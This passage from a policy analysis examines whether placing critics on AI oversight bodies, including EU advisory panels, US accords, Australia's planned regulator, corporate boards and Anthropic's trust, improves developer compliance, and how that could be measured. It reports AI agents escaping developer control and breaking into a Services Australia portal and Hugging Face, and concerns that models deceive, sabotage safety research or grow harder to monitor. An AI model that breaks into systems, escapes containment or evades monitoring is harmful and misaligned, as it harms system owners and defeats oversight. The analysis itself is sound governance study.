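Critics have a guaranteed say only in the first step, and companies have most of the influence in the second. Euronews (2025) reported a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that 54 of the AI standards committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, while civil society made up 9 per cent. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, but a head count leaves little room for bias. A critic might persuade the Commission to request a standard on discrimination, and company engineers might then decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

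If there is no adequate standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and it must consult the Forum about those too. A developer that does not follow the specifications has to show that its own solution is at least as good. This path is better for critics because it leaves out the standards committee. In both cases, though, the Commission does not have to follow the Forum's advice or explain why it didn't.

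For developers of the largest models, a code of practice currently matters more than standards. Thirteen experts drafted it, and about 1,000 participants could comment. Euronews (2025) reported that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that model developers had attended separate workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups, while civil society had limited access. The experts finished the code before the Forum existed. The European Commission says the companies that signed the code now have a Signatory Taskforce, which has held at least four meetings.

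Firms that have to follow a code will have detailed questions about it, so a taskforce is not sinister in itself. But the taskforce means OpenAI does not need the Forum to be heard, and critics on the Forum may end up debating companies that have already settled the important points elsewhere.

In November, members split into groups to discuss AI companions and AI agents, two subjects on which the AI Office may want advice. A formal request for an opinion on agents would be a good test of the Forum. Critics could compare the opinion with what the AI Office did next and point out any differences in the Forum's annual report, which must be public.

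### Sixty independent experts

The Act also created a Scientific Panel, whose members speak for themselves.

| | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 174 appointed and five permanent | 60 |
| Basis for choosing them | Expertise and a balance of interests | Expertise and independence |
| Subject | The whole Act | Mainly general-purpose models |
| Main formal role | Gives opinions on request and advises on standards | Advises on models and can alert the AI Office to serious risks |

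The power to raise an alert brings the Panel much closer to enforcement. After an alert, the AI Office can demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. It can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, so even a small increase in the chance of a fine could justify a lot of extra testing.

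The Panel has already had some influence. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. Good questions make it harder for companies to leave out embarrassing incidents, but the companies still write the answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

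Panel members cannot send a deputy, and they must declare interests that might compromise them, including those of close relatives. The European Commission (2025) promised to publish these declarations. The Commission says most members work at universities and the rest come from public sector bodies, independent research or civil society. Members are independent but not necessarily neutral, and they include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has repeatedly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI. The Panel may therefore contain tougher critics of AI laboratories than some of the Forum's non-profits. But no rule reserves places for critics, and the Commission can replace them when their two-year terms end.

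Expertise does more for compliance with some rules, and representation does more with others. If a model has escaped from a test environment, a computer security specialist will know which logs to ask for, and a consumer advocate probably won't. If a hiring system rejects people because of a disability, an organisation of disabled people may hear about it long before an engineer does. AI safety rules for the largest models are mostly rules where expertise matters more, so the Panel seems more likely than the Forum to catch developers breaking them.

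Experts can also be easier to keep quiet than campaign groups, whose supporters may notice if the campaigning stops. Panel members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and a professor whose research depends on access to a company's models may not want to annoy that company.

The two bodies would be more useful to critics if they worked together. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but only companies that build products on general-purpose models have an express right under the Act to complain to the AI Office about those models. A rights group with evidence about such a model could take it to a Panel member, who could judge whether the evidence was strong enough for an alert. The leaders of the two bodies have met to discuss how their work fits together.

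### Auditors and officials in the United States

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and ignoring it breaks no law. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

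An auditor does part of a critic's job by looking for failures, but checks a company against existing criteria, whereas a critic can also argue that those criteria are too weak. The company also usually hires the auditor, and the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. A critic could help limit this control even without a vote. If a consumer organisation had to approve any change of auditor and received a copy of the report, a developer could not quietly replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

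Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials reached the agreement in private. The agreement appears to let the companies meet regularly to set safety standards, while leaving the government free to threaten them with competition law if they slow down. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson attended the signing, revealed the next morning that he was investigating several signatories, and joined Trump's new Super Intelligence Force a few days later. He now both investigates these companies and helps manage their relationship with the government. Austin suspects that the administration may use the investigation to push for faster development. This is an opinion piece and there is no proof of that motive, but a critic with access to the case would make that use of the investigation harder to hide.

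The critics left out of these meetings may not be a small minority. Austin cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. People often agree with general statements like this without considering the costs, and the result doesn't show whom they would want on a board. Still, it makes it hard to argue that critics speak only for themselves.

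Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is also a member. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that these choices treat model safety as a matter of national security, which needs secrecy, and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Most critics would want to raise those subjects. Secrecy is easier to defend when testing whether a model can help build a weapon than when testing whether it deceives its users.

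The federal government also has a centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why its reports on how safely AI systems performed were no longer public. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

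Some people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give it more of both, so at least one developer does not see a stronger tester as a threat. But when CAISSI published reports, critics outside the government, such as consumer groups, could compare them with a company's own claims without a seat on any oversight body. Now that it has stopped publishing them, critics would need access to the centre itself. The EU's Panel is also bound by confidentiality, but the public at least knows who its members are and when they meet.

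Some state legislators have proposed relying on private inspectors. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Critics could therefore raise concerns without a seat on an oversight body, though they would first need to find out what the auditor had done.

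### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would create a regulator for companies that develop the most advanced AI. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), these companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated rules. The regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government had not published a draft law, and its announcement did not specify which companies the rules would cover, when they would start or who would sit on the regulator. Parliament could therefore still reserve a place for critics when it writes the law.

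Politicians outside the government probably had some influence on the six duties. Each duty matches a recommendation that a parliamentary committee sent to the prime minister in October, and joint committees in Australia normally include opposition members. The committee's full report was due by 30 November. But opposition politicians are not necessarily critics of AI developers, and the committee will not enforce the rules.

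The plan followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website. A review of the incident made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them.

One of the review's recommendations could conflict with a strong role for critics. The review recommends that the government explore limits on how officials can use what companies disclose about incidents and vulnerabilities, so that companies are less afraid to report them. If a critic on the regulator could read the reports and sue over them, those limits would do much less to encourage reporting. Suppose a developer would report eight of its ten near misses a year under the protection, but only three if each report might lead to a lawsuit. The critic would have more power over those three, but the regulator would never learn of five that the developer would otherwise have reported. A law could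 avoid this by letting the critic read the reports and request an inspection, but not use the reports as evidence in court.

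## What happened to critics on boards that AI and technology companies set up?

A company can set up an oversight body without new legislation. It can choose the members itself and put them to work within weeks, but it can usually close the body just as quickly. The table shows how disagreements turned out at five bodies inside or alongside technology companies.

| Body | Who chose the members | What they could decide | What happened when people disagreed |
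|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council (2019) | Google | Nothing (advice only) | Google's staff objected to a member, and Google closed the council |
| Axon's ethics board (2018–2022) | Axon | Nothing (advice only) | Axon announced a product like one the board had opposed, and most members resigned |
| OpenAI's board (2023) | The existing directors | Who ran the company | The board dismissed the chief executive, who returned within five days |
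| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Meta at first, now the Board | Whether particular posts stay up | Meta follows rulings on posts but can reject wider recommendations |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (since 2023) | Anthropic at first, now the trustees | Who fills most seats on Anthropic's board | No dispute has become public |

None of these bodies reserved a seat for an outside group that opposed the company, so none had a critic seat in the full sense. They are still evidence of how companies treat disagreement from people with some formal role.

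### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition. Google wanted a range of views, and the members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One of the other members withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

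The council never had the chance to oppose anything Google did. But James was a dissenter in the eyes of the staff who protested, and only Google's goodwill protected her seat. If a charter had let outside organisations pick the members, employees might have objected just as strongly, but Google could have replied that it had not chosen them.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. The members could only advise, but they published their reports. In 2019 they advised against putting facial recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed. The board had argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough, so Axon may have given up little by following its advice.

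In 2022 Axon consulted the board on a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers when they might otherwise shoot someone. The members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon announced that it would develop armed drones for use in schools. It had not consulted the board about the much broader plan. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

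The resignations from Axon's board may have had more effect than its vote, although many other people were also criticising the drones. But once the members had resigned, they could no longer see Axon's plans or object to the next one. Axon later replaced the board with a new advisory council.

### OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's directors had far more power than Axon's advisers. In 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

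After four OpenAI directors dismissed Altman, most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire them. The directors had to choose between taking Altman back and overseeing a company with hardly any staff. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it.

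This was a dispute about trust in a chief executive, so it is only indirect evidence about compliance with safety rules. Still, if a majority of the directors could not make their most important decision last, a single critic on a similar board would probably do no better without support from outside the board. That support might come from a regulator that could enforce the decision, or from staff who understood the reasons for it. The directors may have lost the support of staff because they gave them very little explanation.

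OpenAI has since created a Safety and Security Committee. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, points out that the committee did not prevent OpenAI from adding mental health features to its chatbot, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. Because the committee's decisions are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether it objected and was overruled or never objected.

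### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts. Meta chose the four original co-chairs and then picked the other early members with them. The Board now does its own recruiting and has 21 members, according to Just Security. They sit as individuals and do not represent organisations. The article favours having fewer lawyers and more young people, ordinary users and people who label data for AI.

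The Board issues binding decisions on posts and non-binding recommendations on Meta's policies. In 2023, for example, it reviewed a video that Meta had left on Facebook, in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

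Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. They also report that, by the Board's own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. A committee of the Board tracks Meta's responses and publishes its assessment. The Board might prefer a high figure because it suggests influence, but it also has a reason to record Meta's refusals, since publicity is the main pressure it can apply.

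Counting partial adoption makes the figure hard to interpret. Suppose Meta carried out 90 of 300 recommendations fully, 135 partly and 75 not at all. Its adoption rate would be 75 per cent if partial changes counted and 30 per cent if they did not. Meta may also have already been planning some of the changes. If the Board asks for less because it expects Meta to refuse, the adoption rate will rise even though Meta has conceded nothing more.

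Meta appears to have obeyed the Board's rulings on posts. In one recent case it restored a video it had wrongly taken down, in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams. Such rulings take little effort to carry out, and anyone can check whether Meta has done so. But they cover very little of what Meta does. Users post billions of items a day, so the Board's influence over nearly all of them depends on its recommendations.

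Meta has obeyed rulings on individual posts, and a similar ruling at an AI developer might concern a single chatbot answer. A binding order not to release a model could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and Meta's compliance over posts is weak evidence that a developer would obey such an order.

Meta can also change the policies that the Board interprets. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board had no power to stop this, because it can enforce rules only in individual cases. In April it criticised Meta for acting hastily and for not publishing any assessment of how the changes would affect human rights. The Board member who wrote the Just Security article also publicly denounced Meta's retreat from moderating content, so membership evidently does not silence everyone.

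Meta funds the Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Because the trust is separate and irrevocable, Meta cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by taking back money it has already paid in. But Meta is the only contributor and could refuse to pay more when the money runs out. Just Security recommends an industry-wide fund and argues that the Board should be able to present its annual report directly to Meta's directors and have it reach shareholders.

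Shareholders might have a reason to read it. The same article cites research on 52 listed American companies, which found less volatile share prices at companies with formal ways of accounting for social risks. However, that may be because stable companies are more likely to set up such arrangements.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect and remove the directors who are to hold a majority of its board seats, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

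The trust has places for five people. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, the four members in October were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard

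None of the trustees represents an outside group. Shah and Fontaine lead organisations, but those organisations did not appoint them to the trust and cannot replace them. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since its four members' careers have been in global health, security policy, economics and physics. They could still judge whether managers had answered a safety question properly, but they would probably need specialists to tell them which questions to ask.

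The fifth place became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. According to Anthropic (2026), trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. But the prospect of a senior job at Anthropic could make a trustee reluctant to upset the company. Nothing suggests that it influenced Cuéllar. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave would remove the doubt in future cases.

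A vacancy on the board of directors can matter even more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board's seven seats as of 7 October. The trust could fill four, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks ties, so the trust's directors could not win an ordinary vote without the support of at least one shareholder-elected director. Amodei could not break a tie if he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably cover a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not be enough to dismiss him.

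Shareholders may also be able to overrule the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. OpenAI's chief executive and most of its staff defeated its directors in 2023, and a similar coalition at Anthropic could apparently defeat the trust by a lawful vote.

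How the trustees would behave in a serious dispute is unknown. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safeguards. The policy then in force required the board to consult the trust before changing it, but the trustees' advice is not public. They may have objected, or they may have thought the change was sensible because competitors had made no such promise.

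Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative but complain that it operates in almost complete secrecy. In early October, neither its governing agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public, so outsiders could not rule out that the trust had promised to appoint certain kinds of directors. The trust does have some rights to information. For example, Anthropic must tell it before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

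Because the trust controls most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust appears to have elected.

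### Independent trustees or representatives?

Anthropic chose independent individuals as trustees rather than reserving places on the trust for groups such as a union, a consumer group and a human rights organisation. As a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance profit against the public interest. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides shareholders, or give them incentives that match the public's interests. The company wanted trustees with relevant expertise and no financial stake to provide that accountability and those incentives.

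This argument supports independent trustees over representatives in some respects. A union delegate has to look after her members, and might accept a riskier model in return for a promise about jobs. An independent trustee has no members to bargain for, and can also consider people who have no organisation to speak for them, such as future generations. A company can also look for a trustee who understands computer security, whereas a consumer group would probably nominate someone who understands consumers.

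A representative's supporters may be able to replace her if she goes quiet, but nobody outside the trust can replace a trustee who does the same. Trustees who elect their own successors may also prefer people who think as they do. The American medical boards that became tougher once they were independent of state governments offer mild support for independence. But those boards became independent of politicians, whereas an AI company's trustees need to be independent of the company.

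Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". That is useful in someone who has to resist pressure, but it doesn't make him an opponent of Anthropic, and he may well agree with its managers about most things. Anthropic could have both independent thinkers and opponents as members if it let an outside organisation fill the fifth place. The four independent trustees would keep their majority, and the new member could ask about risks they had not considered.

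### Evaluators with access but no vote

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same and would share more details soon. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces both posts. According to Mowshowitz, giving evaluators this access is the only part of Amodei's plan to slow AI development that Anthropic will carry out without the rest of the industry.

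Most critics depend on what managers choose to show them. Access like this could solve that problem by letting evaluators read internal messages and test results. But the pledge does not give evaluators a vote on whether to release a model, and they are not necessarily dissenters.

The value of evaluators' findings depends on whom they can tell. The developer in the earlier example complies only if its chance of being penalised is above one in six. The oversight body notices a fifth of violations and penalises half of those, so the chance is 10 per cent. If evaluators raise the share of violations that someone notices to 60 per cent but can report only to the company's managers, the chance of an outside penalty stays at 10 per cent. If they can also report to the oversight body, and it still penalises half of the violations it knows about, the chance rises to 30 per cent and the developer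 complies.

American consumer advocates seem to have influenced electricity prices without having a vote. Embedded evaluators would be in a similar position if they had a fixed term, secure funding, and the right to take serious findings to a regulator. Without those protections, an evaluator who wants to keep working with a developer has a reason to soften any public criticism of it.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

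Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body that they would run together. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The report relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI had already confirmed that the three were working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body does not appear to have launched yet.

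Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors, whom the companies also need under the White House Accord. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the authority's enforcement powers remain unclear. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

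ETV Bharat adds that the authority would turn the three companies' existing safety promises into practical benchmarks. That would make it easier to see whether they kept those promises. But the founders would have largely chosen the standards themselves, so high compliance might not mean that they had changed anything.

There is no mention of a seat for critics or members of the public in any of the published accounts. The companies have approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about running the authority, but a chief executive with government experience is not a substitute for a critic on the board. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body of this kind in July and expected most of its money to come from industry.

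The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. Its board includes industry governors and public governors. Firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large firms. Three more industry seats go to particular types of business.

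Public governors must outnumber industry governors, so ten industry governors require at least 11 public ones. One public governor who regularly sided with the firms could cancel that majority. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but they do not have to represent investors or want stricter rules. The board also appoints them, which makes them more like Anthropic's trustees than holders of critic seats. American securities law comes closer to a critic seat by requiring at least one director who is representative of investors and of the companies that issue securities.

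The small-firm seats would be useful in AI too. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" and asks who will help write the rules. If the new authority reserved seats for smaller developers and let them elect the holders, Gomez and his allies could challenge a rule that only the largest companies could afford to follow. They would be dissenters, but they might want weaker safety rules as well as fairer ones, so their seats would not replace a critic seat.

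FINRA also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and usually invites public comments first, so critics without a seat can object. Firms can appeal FINRA penalties to the SEC, which can also sanction FINRA or remove a director who has, without reasonable justification, failed to enforce the rules. If the AI authority had no supervisor, its founders could give critics a majority of the seats and take those seats away once the critics voted for something expensive.

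Nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public has to join FINRA, which can fine firms or expel them. Expulsion usually ends a brokerage's business, so brokers would have a strong reason to obey FINRA even if it had no public governors. AI developers could stay out of the new authority unless a law or their customers pushed them to join. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

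## Can an effect on AI developers' compliance be measured?

If the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning reserves a seat for a critic, it will be natural to ask whether the companies behave better afterwards. No published study appears to link who sits on an AI oversight body to how the developers under it behave. In the closest research, Kallina and colleagues looked at how companies consult stakeholders while building products. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that outside reviews would probably make developers follow their own safety policies more closely, but it does not measure this effect.

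To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare the membership of each oversight body with the conduct of the firms it oversees. Membership is mostly public, but good data on compliance are much harder to find.

### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per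 cent.

A low score may mean only that a company disclosed little, not that it broke its word, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. Companies averaged 23 per cent on protecting model weights, for example, but describing their security in detail might help thieves. (The paper's abstract gives 17 per cent. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the results table but is listed elsewhere in the paper as scoring zero.) The indicators also left room for judgement. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the points, when guessing would have produced agreement on about half.

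High scores can be equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92 per cent on watermarking, their best result, partly because those that make no audio or images got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also didn't score the companies' conduct before 2023, so the results can't show whether the promises changed anything.

The study contains one comparison between members of a body and other companies. Six of the 16 companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten, and every member outscored every non-member. If membership and scores were unrelated, the chance of the six members getting the six highest scores would be 1 in 8,008.

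The 34-point gap is still poor evidence that the forum improved anyone's conduct. Its members include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford more staff to write safety documents. Membership also directly helped companies score on one indicator, which rewarded sharing information about risks through a forum and accounts for about three points of the gap. The forum's published guidance may have helped its members too, but these explanations can't be separated using the scores. Because the forum's members are all developers, the comparison also provides no evidence about the effect of including critics.

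A later index, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is more relevant because it scores oversight itself. It examined the safety policies of 12 developers. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90 per cent for oversight by the board of directors, Anthropic scored 25 per cent, and the other nine scored 10 per cent or less. Anthropic was the only developer with a clear oversight body outside its board.

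These scores rate what companies promise in their policies. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for a policy that lets a board committee demand reports from managers and lets the board reverse managers' decisions. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The committee's decisions are secret, and the index can't show whether it had ever used its powers. The index also doesn't record whether anyone on these bodies opposes the company.

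### Disputed breaches and rewritten rules

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that violates its own framework can also break the law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of doing so.

The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to act on its own for long periods.

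The second accusation followed the release of GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

A researcher could check the second accusation fairly easily by seeing whether the assessments are online. Whether the first is true depends on how one reads the framework. If a critic on an oversight body persuaded it to adopt the stricter reading, recorded breaches could rise without any change in conduct, so a study would need to report its results under both readings.

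A developer can also stay compliant by changing the rule. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to wait for adequate safeguards, so it may be free to do things that would have broken the old version. A researcher who checked Anthropic only against the policy in force at the time could not tell whether its behavior had changed.

Suppose a developer fulfils nine of the ten duties in its policy. It then deletes three duties, including the one it was neglecting, and stops doing the other two. Its compliance rises from 90 to 100 per cent because it fulfils all seven remaining duties, but measured against the original ten, it falls to 70 per cent. Researchers could separate compliance from stringency by scoring every developer against both the old and the new version of its policy. SB 53 makes this easier because it requires a large developer that materially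 changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Failures that outsiders hear about late

Researchers can count a breach only after somebody discovers it, and the developer is often the first to know. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and the Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI.

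Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent gained access on 19 June. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia's inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

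OpenAI therefore gave notice 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. The company said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government also ordered an inquiry into why its security agencies had missed the intrusion, as KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reported.

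OpenAI's delay looks less bad when compared with Services Australia's own record. The agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator after learning of them, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The comparison is rough because those breaches involved personal information and the Medicare incident apparently did not. The delay also may not have been a failure of compliance, because Australia announced its plan for mandatory reporting of AI security breaches only in November, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

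The European Commission already has a reporting rule, but it too depends heavily on what companies tell it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public knew, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office later found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

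On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, a fall in reported incidents could mean that companies are missing more of them.

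It is uncertain whether the summer incidents broke EU law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply to the testing itself, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. Until a court decides, researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to count a given break-in as a breach of the law.

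AI developers sometimes learn of a failure only from the victim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, reports OpenAI's statement that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond blog posts, public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The allegations are unproven. OpenAI says that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major laboratory has the same problem.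 But if a state with subpoena power struggles to get these records, academics will probably have more difficulty.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

A critic who persuades a developer to search harder for incidents could make its record look worse. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Suppose a developer has 20 incidents a year and notices five of them. After a critic joins its oversight body, it has 12 incidents and notices nine. Real incidents have fallen by 40 per cent, but reported incidents have risen by 80 per cent. Researchers who studied coal mines could check reported injuries against deaths, but a victim may not notice when software breaks into its server.

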